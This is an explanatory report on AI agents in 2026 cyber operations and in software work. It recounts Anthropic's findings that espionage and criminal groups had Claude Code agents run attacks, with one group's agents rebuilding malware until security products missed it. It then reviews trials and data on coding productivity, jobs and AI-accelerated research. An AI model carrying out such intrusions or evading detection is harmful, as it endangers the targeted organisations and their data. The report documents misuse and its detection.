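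Anthropic's answer is also a clearer justification for giving these abilities to defenders than for selling them to the general public. Restricting access would have drawbacks, since small organisations need protection too and attackers can turn to freely downloadable models. But Anthropic now restricts some abilities. It says safeguards on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models greatly reduce their capacity for harmful cyber tasks, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on them up to August 2026. If those safeguards remain effective, Anthropic can release a model while withholding many of the abilities GTG-1002 used, though this would somewhat hinder legitimate security testers.

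### Wider use in 2026

The US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign. Logan Graham, who led the company's team for testing dangerous capabilities, appeared at a hearing on 17 December 2025.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found state services, criminal gangs and lone individuals using AI agents the way GTG-1002 had. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. By then, anyone could download software that reproduced much of the framework GTG-1002 had built.

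One group, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The operators stepped in mainly to revise the instructions that guided Claude Code. In another case, criminals broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work.

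The September report is better evidence than its predecessor because outsiders can check more of it. It names the malicious programs and includes indicators of compromise, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian group's methods in July. Readers still can't tell from the report how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases.

### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

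Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its rules, as Nolan reported. That would be about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the period's $33.2 billion in revenue.

Only some of that money can have come from hackers. The estimate covers breaches of usage policies or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). The rules Anthropic enforces include its usage policy, terms of service and list of supported regions, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). A company in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude could therefore breach these rules by using Claude to write ordinary software. Some of the money may also have come from rival developers who train models on Claude's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic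 details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. The prospectus does not name the customers or break down the total by type of breach.

The estimate covers what these customers paid before Anthropic limited or ended their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate may rise if Anthropic discovers breaches it had missed. Anthropic expanded its enforcement in August and September and expects the share to shrink, though it warned that banned users can return through new accounts. Anthropic earns money from these users until it catches them, so stricter enforcement directly reduces revenue, which it told investors could slow its growth.

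### The NCSC's finding

The best outside evidence on the broader trend came on 24 November 2026, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, the agency found that agents cost little to run, and that they worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers. But it also found that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, gave the typical attacker no new capability and were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of their activity.

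This supports both the critics in the 2025 dispute, who said defenders did not face new methods, and Anthropic, which said agents would make the old ones cheaper and more widespread. It doesn't show how much of the rise involved Claude, since the NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to attack frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The finding that defenders did not face new methods may also soon be out of date. In December the agency followed it with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in the leading models had changed the risk for every organisation.

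## Trials, surveys and job data on automating software work

On 10 March 2025, two weeks after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, Dario Amodei forecast that within three to six months the world would reach a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it. In the transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he did not limit the forecast to his own company. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, though he thought AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

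Amodei's forecast fell due between June and September 2025. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded, about seven months after he made it, that it had probably not come true even inside Anthropic. By January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the share at "pretty much 100%" across the company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower figure for May 2026, when Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code. That figure covers only lines merged to production, while the higher estimates include scripts and experimental code. The forecast therefore came roughly true at Anthropic, but some months late.

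The 90% forecast was much further off elsewhere. In February 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, at about 4%. Including rival agents and code pasted from chatbots would raise AI's share, but the total would probably still be far below 90%.

Even a correct forecast would have left open the larger questions of whether programmers would finish more work and whether companies would cut jobs. If checking the agent's code takes as long as typing it used to, a programmer can let AI write everything and finish no more work than before. If programmers do finish more, their company can cut jobs or keep everyone and build more software.

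### METR's trials of working speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial, run for METR, of whether AI makes programmers faster. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

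Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, among developers who knew their large, demanding projects very well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked matters more today, because much of the later evidence consists of programmers' own estimates.

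METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but their confidence intervals include zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

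Suppose that developer also has a second task that takes two hours with or without AI. Across both tasks, AI would save 18 hours out of 22. If the developer submits only the second task, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the speed-up, though it can't tell by how much. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some from taking part. Some participants worked on something else while an agent ran, so they struggled to report how long each task had taken.

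The refusals show that developers had come to value AI highly, but not how much time it saved. The developers in the first trial were also convinced that AI was helping them.

### What programmers learn when AI helps

Shen and Tamkin (2026) met similar resistance in their work for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. In two of the pilot studies, a quarter to a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings before running the main experiment, which was part of Anthropic's research fellows programme.

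One trial involved 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could consult a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could supply complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The widest gap was on debugging questions. During the tasks, people without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

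The assistant saved little time. The AI group averaged about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did. Some participants who had the assistant spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write the code were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more whichever approach they took.

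A quiz taken minutes after a short exercise can't show what happens to someone's skills over a year. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their study did, because agents require less thought from the user. If they are right, companies could run short of people able to check the agents' work. Users who understand their task also get better results from Claude Code.

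### Estimates by the people using AI

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive as a result. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and to keep design decisions for themselves.

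Employees also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise, including documentation, extra tests and convenient internal tools. Such work adds to output without replacing hours a programmer would have spent on it. Some spent more time on tasks with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up its code.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of their work from its effect on the value. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of two days works much faster, but adds little value if the project barely needed the chart. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

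Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

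### More code per engineer

Measuring code output avoids the errors of self-assessment. In a May 2026 podcast, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *Claude Code负责人谈爆发式增长背后的80倍需求与Agent革命* (2026), Cherny said that code output per engineer at Anthropic had risen about 250% since Claude Code arrived, to about three and a half times the earlier level. Richmond's *Anthropic Technical Expert* (2026) reports that a month later Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code and Cowork teams, put quarterly code output at eight times its 2021–2025 level.

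Fung's figure matches one in *When AI builds itself* for lines of code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026. Cherny's may differ only because it is older, since output was climbing steeply. Both measure the volume of code, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

More code can mean worse work. The best repair for the online shop's discount bug changes one line. An agent might instead add 50 lines by writing a second discount function beside the faulty one, and someone would have to maintain both.

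Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate how much the extra code increased research output. The simplest version of the calculation treats a researcher's output as the square root of the product of code and all other work, which gives the two equal weight. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result depends on the new lines being as useful as the old ones. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Correcting for that lowers the estimated gain to about 2.1 times. If half the remaining code also had almost no value, the gain would be about 1.5 times. Kwa still thinks coding agents have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers produce, but others at METR disagree.

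Kwa's formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, which is often untrue. If an engineer spends half the week writing code and half deciding what to build and reviewing the results, and every change needs as much review as before, then making the writing instantaneous would at most double the number of changes the engineer finishes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this limit, because human review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

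Cherny described the same sequence at a conference in June, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. Once Claude Code had removed the delay in writing code, reviewing it became the constraint, followed by maintenance and security. Anthropic now has teams of Claude agents review each change before a person approves it, and Cherny said they catch "pretty much every bug". But when Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on Claude.ai, it found that automated review would have caught about a third of them. Those bugs were unusually hard to catch, since the company's engineers had already missed them, but they were also the bugs that reached customers.

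### The quality of Claude's code

Line counts don't measure code quality. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

When staff gave Claude problems with no clear specification, it succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. A session counted as a success if a Claude judge found that the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction, so the figures don't account for faults discovered later. Even in an unsuccessful session, a flawed draft can save an engineer hours if fixing it, including finding the faults, takes less time than starting over.

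### Jobs for young workers

If companies need fewer programmers, employment should eventually fall. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Because this is a relative decline, it doesn't mean that AI eliminated 13% of those jobs. For example, if employment fell from 100 to 96 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 110 in less exposed ones, the relative decline would be about 13%, but exposed jobs would have fallen by only 4%.

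By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the jobs most exposed to AI held steady or kept growing. Employers can reduce hiring without dismissing anyone, so a change may affect young applicants long before it shows up in total employment.

The timing of a fall doesn't establish its cause, because several things changed at once. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but interest rates had risen sharply that year and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Each could have reduced openings for junior programmers. The Stanford researchers partly addressed this by comparing workers within the same firm, so the gap can't be explained just by AI-exposed workers having joined weaker companies. But a shock that hit junior programmers at most firms could still explain it.

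Coding agents can't have started a decline that began in 2022, since Claude Code did not exist until 2025, but they could have deepened it later. A stronger test would compare similar companies that adopted agents at different times and check whether hiring fell after each adoption. It would also need data from 2026, when Anthropic's code output rose most steeply.

### Faster software and faster AI research

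AI companies have a particular reason to automate programming because much of their research consists of writing and running code. Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026 according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that this automation is already speeding up AI development. Better models write research code faster, which helps researchers build better models. If this process goes far enough, a model could design its own successor.

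Claude is already very good at research with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

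In another project, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, whereas two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

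Anthropic acknowledges that choosing problems and judging results may be the part of research that matters most. But it argues that great new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If Claude does that work, each researcher can direct many more projects, even if Claude never develops good judgement.

This is a good argument that research will speed up, but it doesn't show by how much. Researchers need computing power as well as code, and faster programming doesn't provide more of it. Kwa cites a formula that gives computing nearly as much weight as labour, under which making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research only about 1.8 times as fast. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) nonetheless criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up.

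Anthropic's evidence about its models' research judgement is mixed. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher using Claude Code had gone down an unhelpful path, and had models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.
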